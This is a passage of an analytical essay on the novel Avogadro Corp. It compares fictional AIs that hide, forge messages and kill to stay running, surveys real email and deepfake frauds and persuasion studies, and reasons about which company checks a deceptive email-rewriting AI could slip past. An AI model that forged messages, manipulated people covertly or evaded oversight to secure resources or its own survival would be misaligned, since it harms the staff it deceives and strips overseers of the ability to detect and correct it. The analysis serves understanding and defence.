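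HARLIE is in the same predicament as ELOPe, but its managers have a defense that Gary Mitchell lacks. They know when HARLIE is the one arguing for keeping it running, and they can discount the argument because HARLIE has a stake in it. Mitchell reads the same argument in an email from an engineer who seems to have nothing to gain. The people who side with HARLIE also do so knowingly, so the novel shows an AI that wins allies rather than one that manages without them.

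### Programs that nobody suspects

Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) begins with a program that hides its existence. In 1974 Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, writes software that follows communication links to other computers, tries to break into them and copies itself onto each one it captures. It records its failures to improve later attempts. The university detects the program and expels him. He continues working on it with rented computer time and adds features that help it avoid detection. When it begins to spread, he sends another program to kill it, gets no response and assumes that this has worked.

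Three years later, Gregory's boss at a programming firm receives a message asking him to call Gregory to the operator's terminal. Gregory at first thinks he is chatting with a person at a remote site, then realizes it is P-1, which has taken over almost every computer in the United States, including 20,000 mainframes with a total of 5,800 megabytes of memory. (The computing magazine *BYTE* later complained that IBM's machines of the 1970s were far less capable than the novel made them.) P-1 tells him that its instructions to look for more resources and avoid detection were close enough to hunger and fear to start it thinking. Gregory had wanted only to avoid getting caught again, much as David Ryan wants only to get past a deadline.

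Since its release, P-1 has needed no knowing help, but it has captured only computers. It now wants a home in Pi-Delta, a secure government installation that can run unattended for long periods, but the security procedures there keep it out. It also wants a new kind of memory that nobody has yet built at the size it needs. It turns to Gregory for help with both and tells him what it is. P-1 gives him grant money, and he and his wife start a company to develop the memory and bring in its inventor, Dr. Hundley.

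Thomas Ryan's P-1 can take over machines in secret, but it has to hire someone to make new ones. Ryan therefore puts the limit of secret influence roughly where Erik Wecks did when he complained that ELOPe gets weapons too easily. Hertling, by contrast, lets ELOPe order physical things by email.

Hiring also gives P-1's enemies a person they can track down. Burke, a Navy investigator, works out that the intruder at Pi-Delta is a program and traces it to Gregory. After Burke threatens Gregory with prison, Gregory and Hundley go to Pi-Delta and persuade P-1 to serve as its security monitor. An investigator could not have used an unwitting helper this way, because the helper would not have known whom to approach.

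P-1 decides that Burke is dangerous and kills him by falsifying a flight controller's screen. The controller gives the pilot bad instructions, and the plane crashes. The controller is an unwitting helper who trusts his screen as a clerk at Avogadro trusts her inbox, though the false display isn't a forged message because nobody's name is on it. The military later attacks the building, soldiers kill Gregory as he tries to protect the program, and P-1 blows up the building. Months later, a terminal at Waterloo prints a joke in Pig Latin, so some of P-1 has evidently survived.

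The system in Charles Stross's *Rule 34* (2011), which grew out of spam filtering, is harder to notice because it may never need to give anyone an order. A review in the science fiction magazine Strange Horizons identifies spam as the book's central concern, including how people create it, get it past filters and try to stop it. In the preceding novel, *Halting State*, the most common use of AI is a filter that might label an email "job offer, vaguely menacing", according to Crooked Timber's *Why you should read Charles Stross* (2009). Unlike ELOPe, which studies the recipient to help the sender, such a filter judges the sender's intentions for the recipient's benefit.

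The filter in *Rule 34* has moved on from blocking spam to getting rid of spammers. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2012) explains in *Nudge Science Fiction II* that the system models individual people and their weaknesses. It uses these models to identify spammers and online swindlers, and then to find people who can be brought to attack them. It manipulates the cues around these people instead of instructing them, and feeds the paranoia of those who are already unstable. A reader who commented on Farrell's post added that the system also steers dangerous people toward one another so that they neutralize each other.

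This method needs no forged sender. A man whose fears the filter has been feeding acts for what he takes to be his own reasons, so he has no suspicious request to verify and may not even know that he has helped. But the filter has less control over what he does than it would with a forged email. A manager's email can specify which servers to move and by when, and most employees will comply whatever their temperament. A program would have to know someone extremely well to get him to do a particular thing through cues alone. Farrell thought that manipulation this sophisticated was unlikely ever to happen, though he also doubted that Stross meant it as a prediction.

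Inspector Liz Kavanagh of the Edinburgh police investigates the gruesome, inventive deaths of spammers and learns of similar cases elsewhere in Europe. A single death might look like a private quarrel or a bizarre accident, so only someone who hears about several can see the pattern, as Gene Keyes does with his printouts. Farrell notes, however, that the police themselves become an arm of the algorithms, so Kavanagh may be both closing in on the system and doing its work.

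### The Mailman's slow letters

Vernor Vinge's 1981 novella *True Names* is the best comparison for a machine that hides its identity. Hackers who call themselves warlocks meet in a shared virtual world under false names, because anyone who learns a warlock's real name can blackmail him. One member, the Mailman, communicates only through a teleprinter in the corner of their meeting hall. A warlock types a message, and an hour or a week later the teleprinter prints a reply of up to several thousand words. Federal agents believe the Mailman is taking over government computers. They have discovered that the novelist Roger Pollack is the warlock Mr. Slippery, and they force him to find out who the Mailman is.

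The Mailman is a program. About ten years earlier, a team at the National Security Agency tried to automate the defense of computer systems. Managers canceled the project, but somebody left a copy running. The program needs hours of processing for a few seconds of conscious thought, so it is too slow for live conversation but can still correspond through written messages.

Pollack is confident that no program could fool him for long, because the ones he has encountered become repetitive and inflexible. But he is thinking of conversation at normal speed. Letters give a slow program time to prepare its replies. Email does too, because nobody at Avogadro would think it odd to wait two hours for an answer.

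The warlocks notice that the Mailman is strange, but they keep assuming that he is a living being. For a long time they take him for "some clown on a simple data set". Later Erythrina, one of the most skilled warlocks, decides that he must be an alien, at least half an hour away by radio and probably in the asteroid belt. Some warlocks, the "werebots", like to pretend that they are humans who can turn into machines. Pollack considers the Mailman the weirdest of these, and so mistakes the program for a human imitating a machine.

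The Mailman speaks through the persona of at least one of its recruits. DON.MAC is a real warlock who has long used a simulator as a stand-in when he is busy. After the Mailman supposedly makes him the secret ruler of Venezuela, his persona stays in the meeting hall and urges the others to join. Erythrina watches it for two thousand hours without detecting a person behind it, and she concludes that the Mailman has killed him. This is very close to a forged message, because a program is speaking in the name of someone the listeners know. The deception is easy because DON.MAC's friends are used to talking to his software and, if Erythrina is right, he is not alive to deny anything.

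Wiley J. Bastard, the next recruit, is a life insurance salesman from Peoria. He knows that he has joined a plot to seize political power, and he expects a country of his own, but he doesn't know that the plotter is a machine. His guilt is useful to the Mailman, because he will keep the plot secret to get his reward. He and DON.MAC remove every page that the teleprinter prints so that the others can't read it. An honest clerk at Avogadro, by contrast, might mention an odd request over lunch.

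Most of the people the Mailman affects never hear from it. The government relies on software to interpret its rules and allocate its resources, and the Mailman rewrites some of this software. As a result, money moves and officials get promoted or transferred in ways the rules don't quite justify. Vinge writes that each change is too small for ordinary employees to suspect anything. They don't know the Mailman exists, while the warlocks know about it but not its identity.

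Paper records expose the tampering, as Keyes's printouts do in *Avogadro Corp* thirty years later. A few departments of the Federal Screw Standards Commission still keep their main records on paper, and someone notices that these don't match the decisions made in the commission's name. Investigators can check the software directly only in the older departments, where they find that about thirty percent of it has been altered. The paper records don't show who did it, and investigators identify the Mailman only when he tries to get into the NSA, which has kept separate systems.

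Even then they are looking for a person, and nobody in the story recognizes the machine from anything it writes. Erythrina works out the truth after she and Pollack have destroyed the Mailman, by studying the remains and tracing them to the original project.

### Orders in the founder's name

The closest match to Hertling's office plot is Robert Harris's *The Fear Index*, published in September 2011, about two months before Hertling's book. It takes place over roughly a day in May 2010 at a Geneva hedge fund founded by Alexander Hoffmann, a physicist whose program VIXAL-4 guides the fund's trading. Hertling can't have taken the idea from Harris, because he had finished his first draft at the end of 2009.

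Hoffmann keeps discovering things he has apparently done. An unknown collector buys all the work at his wife's exhibition, and she is furious because she thinks the buyer was Hoffmann. Someone has posed as him to have surveillance cameras installed throughout his office and home. His business partner, Hugo Quarry, finds that Hoffmann owns the building the fund rents and a warehouse in an industrial district. The warehouse contains computer hardware that nobody authorized, and Hoffmann concludes that VIXAL is responsible.

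Everyone at the fund knows that VIXAL exists and trades, but nobody suspects it of giving orders. The people who put up the cameras presumably thought they were working for Hoffmann. They are unwitting helpers, like Avogadro's staff.

Harris's plot also shows how an outside check can succeed and still do little good. Hoffmann is there to deny that he ordered the cameras, but he once had a breakdown while working at the physics laboratory CERN, and the police inspector on the case learns of it. The inspector already doubts Hoffmann's account of an attack at his home, and a man with that history who insists that he didn't buy his own warehouse sounds ill. Mitchell might have a milder version of this problem. If he disowned an email in his own sent folder, some colleagues would assume that he had forgotten it or was trying to get out of it.

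Hoffmann burns the warehouse down, but VIXAL continues to trade and makes a huge profit from a sudden market crash. When Quarry finds out, he lets the program run the company for the money, whereas Williams hesitates over ELOPe for the sake of peace. Pollack makes a similar choice for his friend Erythrina, who is old and ill and is copying herself into what is left of the Mailman's program. She tells him that he could probably still stop her, and he decides not to. If Gregory is included, three authors besides Hertling have someone learn the truth and side with the machine. This is weak evidence about real people, because giving the machine a human defender makes a story's ending better.

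### The colleague and the product

Vinge's *True Names* briefly mentions the trick central to *Avogadro Corp*, as a prank. Even moderately skilled hackers like to break into an office's computers and imitate instructions from superiors, making "absurd and impossible demands on the local staff". The absurdity amuses the hackers and presumably also gives them away, whereas ELOPe asks for things that a manager might really want.

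ELOPe also usually forges messages from people the recipient already knows. An invented correspondent attracts curiosity, and the warlocks put a great deal of effort into finding out who the Mailman is, whereas nobody at Avogadro wonders who Mitchell is. ELOPe can arrange hundreds of transactions without adding one unfamiliar name to the company's correspondence, so a suspicious employee has no stranger to investigate and will probably suspect a colleague. The disadvantage is that the supposed senders can deny writing the messages, so ELOPe has to keep them and the recipients from comparing notes. The Mailman has no human double who could expose him this way.

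Hertling's plot is peculiar in a second way, because the company asked for the tool that deceives it. Gregory wrote P-1 to break into computers, the NSA wanted the Mailman to protect them, and VIXAL's job is to make money on the markets. A manager who caught any of these programs writing to people to get its way would have known at once that something was wrong. (The Mailman pursues the goal its designers gave it, since it protects the system even from its owners, but they never asked it to recruit anyone.) ELOPe's job is to reword emails to win people over, so catching it doing that would not have alerted a manager.

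Avogadro's staff would therefore find it hard to recognize the evidence. A sender who doesn't remember a sentence in a copy of his message may well conclude that he accepted a suggestion and forgot about it. The company's executives could miss the problem too, because they judge ELOPe by how often it gets people to agree to things, and a program that had begun to manipulate the staff for its own ends could score even higher.

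The problem would also be harder for Avogadro to fix. Hoffmann's fund could in principle cut VIXAL off from everything except the markets and still have the product it wanted, but ELOPe is useless without access to email. Avogadro could keep ELOPe and prevent the forgeries only by making sure that every sender approved the final text before it went out.

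## What forged email already gets from companies

The central assumption of Hertling's novel is that employees will act on a convincing forged email. Fraud is a good test of this because fraudsters send such emails to real employees. People plan these frauds, however, so they don't show whether a program could plan them.

**Business email compromise** is fraud in which criminals use forged or hijacked business email to get staff to send money or data. They may write from an address that resembles a supplier's, or from a real account they have broken into. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3, 2026) counted 24,768 complaints of it in 2025 and put the losses at $3 billion, more than for any other crime it lists except investment fraud. For 2024, the law firm Adams and Reese gives 21,442 complaints and $2.77 billion in losses in *FBI releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*. The 2025 losses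 average about $120,000 per complaint, though a few very large thefts may account for much of the total.

These figures show that thousands of employees comply with forged requests every year, but they don't measure how often such requests succeed, because an employee who deletes one has little reason to report it.

Very little of this money seems to depend on AI. Businesses lost more than $30 million to AI-related business email compromise in 2025, about 1 percent of the total, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The true share may well be higher, since victims often can't tell whether AI wrote an email. But criminals were stealing huge sums this way before software could write a passable business letter, so ELOPe's skill at persuasive wording may matter less than its ability to write in the right person's name.

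### Google, Facebook and the false supplier

Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, registered a company in Latvia under the same name as an Asian manufacturer of computer hardware and opened bank accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. Two American internet companies received emails that seemed to come from the real manufacturer's employees and told them to send the money they owed the manufacturer to those accounts. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison*, puts the total they paid at more than $120 million between 2013 and 2015.

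*Facebook and Google Were Victims of $100M Payment Scam* (Roberts, 2017) identified the two companies as Facebook and Google and the manufacturer as Quanta Computer of Taiwan. Google lost about $23 million in 2013 and Facebook about $98 million in 2015, according to an unnamed source in *Scammer Gets Five Years for $120 Million Theft From Facebook and Google* (Dolmetsch, 2019).

The emails were credible because everything in them was true except the sender and the bank account. Both companies regularly did multimillion-dollar business with Quanta and owed it money for goods it had supplied. An employee who looked up the debt would have found it in the company's own records and felt more confident about paying.

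Rimasauskas also had to satisfy the banks, which might have wondered why such large sums were passing through a little-known Latvian company. Prosecutors say he arranged for them to receive forged invoices, contracts and letters with false stamps in the victims' names. Unlike Gene Keyes, who can rely on paper because he printed it himself, the banks were relying on paper that came from the fraudster.

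It isn't clear what exposed the scheme. A person familiar with the investigation told Roberts that Facebook asked federal prosecutors for help recovering its money. Google said it detected the fraud and promptly alerted the authorities. Quanta would presumably have chased its unpaid bills eventually. When Roberts searched both victims' public filings in 2017, neither had told its investors about the loss. So even if Google understood the trick by 2015, Facebook had little chance of learning from Google's experience.

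Both companies recovered most of the money. Rimasauskas pleaded guilty to wire fraud and received a five-year prison sentence in December 2019. His lawyer said prosecutors had failed to show he was the mastermind, and Dolmetsch notes that nobody had identified his accomplices.

The case is unusually close to the novel. Hertling modeled Avogadro on Google, which became a target because it buys so many servers from Quanta. Some Google employees had told Hertling that, unlike Avogadro's staff, they did much of their work face to face. That habit would help against a forged email from a manager in the same building, but not against one from a supplier in Taiwan. Still, the fraud only diverted payments for servers that Google wanted anyway, and didn't lead anyone at Google to give servers to a project that wasn't supposed to have them.

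### False confirmation at Arup

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in a multinational company's Hong Kong office received a message from someone posing as its UK-based chief financial officer. According to Kong in *‘Everyone looked real’*, the message said that the company had to carry out a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but he put his doubts aside after joining a video meeting where he saw and heard people who seemed to be colleagues he recognized. He sent HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) in 15 transfers to five local bank accounts.

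The company was Arup, the British firm that engineered the Sydney Opera House. In Magramo's *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim*, a spokesperson confirms that the criminals used fake voices and images but says they did not compromise any of the firm's internal systems. Arup has not confirmed the amount, according to ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim*, so the figure comes from the police account.

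The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator, explains that the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance, using public video and audio of the officer they were impersonating. Nobody on screen could respond to the employee. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and gave the rest of their instructions by instant message.

A single question might therefore have exposed them. Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in the police cybercrime bureau, said victims don't ask one because subordinates generally don't interrupt their supervisors. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* also reports him saying that scammers pretend to be very busy and leave as soon as they have given their orders. ELOPe relies on the same deference, but it can answer questions, so it doesn't have to cut conversations short.

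The employee eventually checked with head office in the UK and discovered the fraud, but by then all 15 payments had gone out. Fortune (2024) reports that about a week passed between the first contact and the start of the company's inquiry. However, the first message came in mid-January, and HKFP's *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) dates the police report to January 29, so the fraud may have lasted closer to two weeks.

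He was right to doubt the email, and joining a meeting to see the people involved was sensible. But the fraudsters had arranged the meeting, so it was no more an outside check than replying to the original message. He could have checked independently by calling the London office on its usual number.

Later fraudsters have allegedly used a second person to confirm the story. In November 2026, American prosecutors announced charges against three men over the theft of about $129 million. According to Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud*, the group would contact an accounting employee in the chief executive's name about a confidential deal and ask for a signed nondisclosure agreement. Next they would call the employee using an AI imitation of the executive's voice. The fake executive then referred the employee to a lawyer at an international firm,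 played by another member of the group, usually under a real lawyer's name.

The false lawyer plays the same role as the contact person in Hertling's vacation example, except that he knows he is lying. Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026) reports that one defendant kept a handwritten script with lines to discourage victims from talking to their colleagues. If that is true, the group saw ordinary office conversation as a threat and prepared for it.

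Seniority doesn't reliably protect people either. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026) describes a chief executive who authorized a transfer of $36.3 million after a WhatsApp call from someone posing as the chairman. He discovered the fraud after sending the money, when he checked whether the supposed acquisition was real.

### Which checks ELOPe would meet

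Most of the checks that companies use against these frauds protect payments. In the simplest, an employee who gets new bank details or a strange order phones the supposed sender on a number the company already had, not one from the message. This would probably have stopped the payments to the false Quanta, and it would expose any one of ELOPe's forgeries. But a company that requires a call before paying into a new account may have no such rule for lending servers to another project. Staff would also soon stop calling a vice president about every internal favor, because the calls would annoy him.

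Hong Kong's police recommend calling back too, along with written verification of internal transfers, according to The Standard's *Police arrest 61 in citywide crackdown as phone scams surge*. Written verification makes sense against a criminal who disguises his phone number, but at Avogadro it would backfire if staff did it by email, because ELOPe could write the verification itself.

Many companies also require two people to approve a large payment. This check apparently worked at a New York investment bank in October 2024, when the men charged in 2026 allegedly persuaded an employee to authorize about $2.85 million but the back office stopped the transfer. How well it would work against ELOPe depends on how the second person approves. If she replies "approved" to an email, ELOPe can send the reply for her. If she has to log in to a separate payment system, ELOPe can't approve the payment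 just by controlling her email, unless the system lets users reset their passwords by email. She may also log in and approve the payment herself because she has read the same forged correspondence as her colleague, in which case the second approval adds little protection.

Before paying an invoice, the accounts department matches it against the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. This catches a supplier who bills for goods that nobody ordered or that never came. It would not have caught Rimasauskas, because Google and Facebook had ordered and received the goods. It wouldn't catch ELOPe either, because ELOPe is trying to get equipment and so has good reason to order it from a real supplier and have it delivered. The order, the delivery record and the invoice would agree, and the accounts department wouldn't ask whether the manager named on the order had wanted the equipment.

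An audit might raise that question, as it does for Keyes, but usually only months later. Auditors often examine a sample of transactions and concentrate on the large ones. They could easily choose the purchase of an armed robot, but they would be less likely to notice that three programmers had spent the autumn on a project their department had never agreed to support.

Banks provide another check, one that the company doesn't have to organize. The Hong Kong police recently described a HK$14.5 million fraud that was discovered because the bank alerted the parent company to the size of the transfer. In the United States, IC3 has a team that tries to freeze stolen money. In 2025 it froze $679 million, or 58 percent of what criminals had tried to take in the cases it handled, according to Help Net Security. ELOPe would rarely attract a bank's attention, because moving servers between divisions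 involves no bank and Avogadro's payments to its usual suppliers would look normal.

### One payment or many favors

A fraudster only has to avoid discovery until the money is out of reach. Rimasauskas quickly had the money wired to accounts in several other countries, and the Arup employee learned the truth only after he had made the transfers. Most of what ELOPe gets, however, stays inside Avogadro. If Mitchell discovers in the first month that he never approved the extra servers, he can take them back and ask what else the program has been doing. ELOPe therefore has to keep its early forgeries secret long after they have worked, among people who see each other every day.

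A fraudster can also profit when most targets refuse. The men charged in 2026 allegedly targeted thousands of companies, according to The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026). Prosecutors list six thefts that add up to about $32 million. If the group's other victims lost similar amounts, the $129 million total came from only about two dozen companies, around 1 percent of the targets or less. ELOPe couldn't work with such a low success rate, because it has only one company to deceive and a suspicious employee can warn colleagues.

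But ELOPe should do much better than 1 percent, because it has read everyone's mail. Arup's attackers had to work from public recordings, and their request for secrecy made the employee suspicious. ELOPe can find out which manager has been asking for more capacity, copy the way she usually asks, and send the request in a week when her colleagues expect one. It doesn't need to demand secrecy or mention a new bank account, both of which fraud training teaches employees to look for. If the recipient writes back with a question, ELOPe can intercept it, whereas Rimasauskas had to hope that nobody would write to Quanta at its real address.

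ELOPe also asks for things that companies may guard less carefully than money. If a server costs $5,000, the 5,000 servers ELOPe obtains would be worth $25 million, about what Google or Arup lost. A payment of that size to an outside firm would normally need several signatures, but servers worth that much could move between two divisions because a vice president seemed to want it, and Avogadro would still own them. Staff time is even harder to protect, because a company can't recover the month its best engineers spent making ELOPe faster, while a bank can sometimes freeze a stolen payment.

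Servers have a protection that money lacks because somebody else usually wants them. Google's $23 million came out of a very large budget, and no employee had to manage without it. The divisions that lose machines to ELOPe have their own deadlines and customers, and they will complain. Mitchell first went after ELOPe because it was using capacity he needed for AvoMail. The program can intercept emailed complaints, but it can't stop a manager from raising the shortage in a meeting. Taking idle machines, or a few from each division, would be safer for ELOPe than taking 5,000 at once.

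The frauds are weaker evidence on whether an AI could succeed without knowing accomplices. The employees who paid were deceived, like ELOPe's helpers, but other people knew about the fraud. Rimasauskas registered a company and opened bank accounts. In the 2026 case, one defendant allegedly impersonated lawyers on the phone while the other two laundered the money. An AI that wanted to steal money and keep it might have to find people like them or deceive others into doing their work. ELOPe doesn't have this problem because it never takes the money out of Avogadro, whose own departments will pay the suppliers and plug in the servers.

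## Experiments on messages that software writes or rewrites

The fraud cases show that employees act on forged emails, but the criminals succeeded mostly by impersonating the right person at the right moment. In the novel, ELOPe also rewrites messages to get a particular recipient to agree. Researchers have tested parts of this technique on tens of thousands of people, and Google has built similar email tools.

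Researchers use the term **AI-mediated communication** for messages between people that software has suggested, altered or written. It includes both a one-tap reply such as "Sounds good" and an entire email drafted by software. ELOPe's messages fit the term both before and after Ryan's hidden change, although after the change the sender no longer sees the final wording.

### Google's email assistants

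Google launched Smart Reply in November 2015 in the phone versions of Inbox, an email app it ran alongside Gmail. The feature suggests a few short replies to an incoming email, and the user can send one with a tap or edit it first. Google's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) explains that Smart Reply uses two neural networks. One converts the incoming email into a list of numbers that represents its gist, so that "Are you free tomorrow?" and "Does tomorrow work for you?" produce similar lists. The other uses the list to compose a reply one word at a time. Google trained both networks to predict likely responses.

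An early prototype suggested "I love you" as a reply to almost any email, because people send that phrase so often that it is a safe guess. The engineers fixed this by adjusting each reply's likelihood for how common the reply is in general. Suppose "I love you" has a 2 percent chance of following an email about a meeting and makes up 2 percent of all replies, while "Tuesday works" has a 1 percent chance and makes up 0.1 percent. Dividing the chance by the general frequency gives scores of 1 and 10, so the system suggests "Tuesday works." The adjustment makes the suggestion fit the email better, but the score doesn't measure whether the reply will get the user what he wants.

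When Google launched Smart Reply, Hertling titled his blog post about it "Google announces ELOPe". He wrote that the feature was "not exactly ELOPe" but was getting closer all the time. By May 2017, it accounted for about 12 percent of replies in Inbox on phones, according to Strope and Kurzweil (2017), in *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*.

Smart Compose, which Google announced in May 2018, completes sentences while the user types. Wu (2018) explains in *Smart Compose* that it predicts the next words from the draft so far, the subject line and, in a reply, the previous email. Suggestions had to appear within about a tenth of a second, so Google rejected a slightly more accurate design that was far too slow. Wu's team also hoped to imitate each user's writing style. ELOPe instead tailors text to the recipient, but imitating the sender's style would still help a forger, because the message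 would sound like its supposed sender.

By 2026, Gmail was offering to write entire emails, whereas completions had been short three years earlier, according to the Cornell information scientist Mor Naaman in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. A manager who wants three more programmers can therefore let the software choose her arguments as well as her phrasing.

### Likely words and effective words

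Smart Reply and ELOPe could learn from the same archive of emails. Smart Reply starts from the probability of a reply given the incoming email, P(reply | email), which it can estimate from what people wrote. ELOPe looks for the wording that makes agreement most probable, so it has to estimate P(yes | wording, recipient). That also requires working out how each exchange turned out, which is the outcome analysis that Jacob Perkins considered so difficult.

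The archive could also mislead ELOPe. Suppose two-line requests succeed at Avogadro far more often than long, polite ones, but only because vice presidents write most of them. ELOPe might then favor short requests for everybody. To test whether the wording matters, it would have to send different wordings of similar requests at random and count how often each succeeds. ELOPe could do this secretly, because it controls the live mail.

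*Artificial Influence* (2023) describes another way to aim for an effect, by writing many candidate replies and sending the most persuasive one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, built a system that does this. In their experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI models that tried to change their minds, and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidates, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

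This is the closest these experiments come to ELOPe, and it had a modest effect. Choosing replies this way moved opinions 2.3 points further with open-source models. It raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with one version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. With commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar.

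Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this didn't make the models significantly more persuasive. That result counts against the idea that ELOPe could have picked up its tactics by imitating successful emails in Avogadro's archive. ELOPe would probably do better by predicting how each recipient will react. Perkins had expected that people would need to label thousands of examples by hand, but the researchers didn't need this because the participants rated their own opinions. In an office, a clear yes or no from the recipient could serve the same purpose.

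### How suggestions affect the writer

Suggestions can influence the writer even when the writer is free to refuse them.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. In a survey afterward, 35 percent of those who had written alone said social media was good for society, compared with 45 percent of those whose assistant favored it. Participants with an assistant still wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. Few noticed the bias, and even among people who disagreed with their assistant, only 30 percent thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

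The experiment covered one topic and one session, and the assistant was more one-sided than most real products would be. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and others later extended it to more topics. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments in which a total of 2,582 participants wrote about standardized testing, the death penalty, felon voting, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions moved almost half a point toward the assistant's side on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. They moved even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

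The team also warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others right after they finished writing, but neither reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the researchers, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation. The study measured only short-term effects, so participants' opinions may have reverted within weeks.

These results suggest a way for ELOPe to gain support without forging anything. Suppose an engineer begins an email to Gary Mitchell about the overloaded servers, and the assistant offers to add that the trial is going well. He might accept the words, or delete them and still be slightly less annoyed with the project. If he accepts, he unwittingly helps ELOPe, and because he approved every word, he would confirm the message if someone phoned to check it, whereas a call would expose a forgery. However, the participants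 were writing about public policy, which most of them probably didn't deal with every day. An engineer who has to keep AvoMail running will be harder to sway about his own servers.

Suggested wording also changes what people think of the sender. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 219 pairs of online workers discussed a policy issue for about seven minutes. Google's suggested replies were available at random to both partners, one or neither. Participants rated partners who used more of the suggestions as more cooperative and felt closer to them. But they gave lower ratings the more they suspected their partner of using suggestions. Their suspicions correlated only weakly (0.22) with actual use.

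*Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and relationships, attributes such reactions less to AI itself than to the belief that the sender has outsourced the effort. People therefore have a reason to hide the help they get from software, and ELOPe's secrecy would look less unusual in an office where everyone hid such help. But Hohenstein's participants weren't asking each other for anything, so the experiment doesn't show that people are more likely to grant a friendlier sender's request for servers.

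### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that tested whether AI can persuade better than skilled people. In three of them, participants discussed a British policy issue by text with either an AI or a human. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and professional canvassers. They competed for cash prizes, and the debaters also chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours.

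On the 100-point scale, the AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than the ordinary workers did, 5.9 further than the canvassers and 4.6 further than the debaters. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the human groups.

Much of this advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Messages with more checkable claims persuaded people more, and whether the claims were true made little difference. Participants were bad at telling when their partner had made something up.

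A program that forges emails would have to give up most of that advantage. If Mitchell usually writes three sentences, ELOPe can't send three hundred words full of statistics in his name without making people suspicious. At his usual length, it might still persuade as well as a coached debater, which is probably better than Mitchell can. False claims would also be riskier at Avogadro than in the experiments, because a colleague may know how many servers the company has.

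A single email is also less persuasive than a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to an AI moved opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a 200-word message from one. ELOPe could continue the conversation by answering replies in Mitchell's name, but each answer would be another forged statement that Mitchell might have to explain later.

### A real donation

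People can change an opinion without giving anything up, so the 2026 team also tested whether an AI could persuade them to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after a text conversation. Some talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Others talked to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, and a control group had a conversation about something else. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

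Much of the difference came from the size of the gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. This matters for ELOPe because many office requests, such as a request to approve an order, can only be granted or refused, with no equivalent of a larger gift.

The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI, so some donors may have done what an AI asked without knowing it was an AI. But the AI asked them to give to a well-known charity, and they risked at most a pound that they had just received. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the results may differ when more is at stake.

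The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one. This fading would matter little when ELOPe needs a single approval, because the servers stay in place after the manager loses enthusiasm. ELOPe would have to do more to keep a founder's support all year.

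It isn't clear how much it would help to warn the recipients. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, earlier research found that labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But a more specific warning may work. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Before talking to ChatGPT about economic policy, some of them read that its training data leaned toward the party they opposed, and this made ChatGPT less persuasive. Avogadro's employees might likewise ignore a notice that software edits their mail, but become suspicious if they learned that it favors one project.

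### Tailoring the message to the person

The experiments suggest that tailoring a message to its recipient might matter less than Perkins assumed when he estimated how many language models ELOPe would need.

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring an AI's replies to each participant. They told the AI what the participant thought about the issue and why, trained models on conversations that included such details along with facts such as age and party, and used the same information to select replies. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point in any of the studies. Telling the AI to focus on facts and evidence added about 2.3 points.

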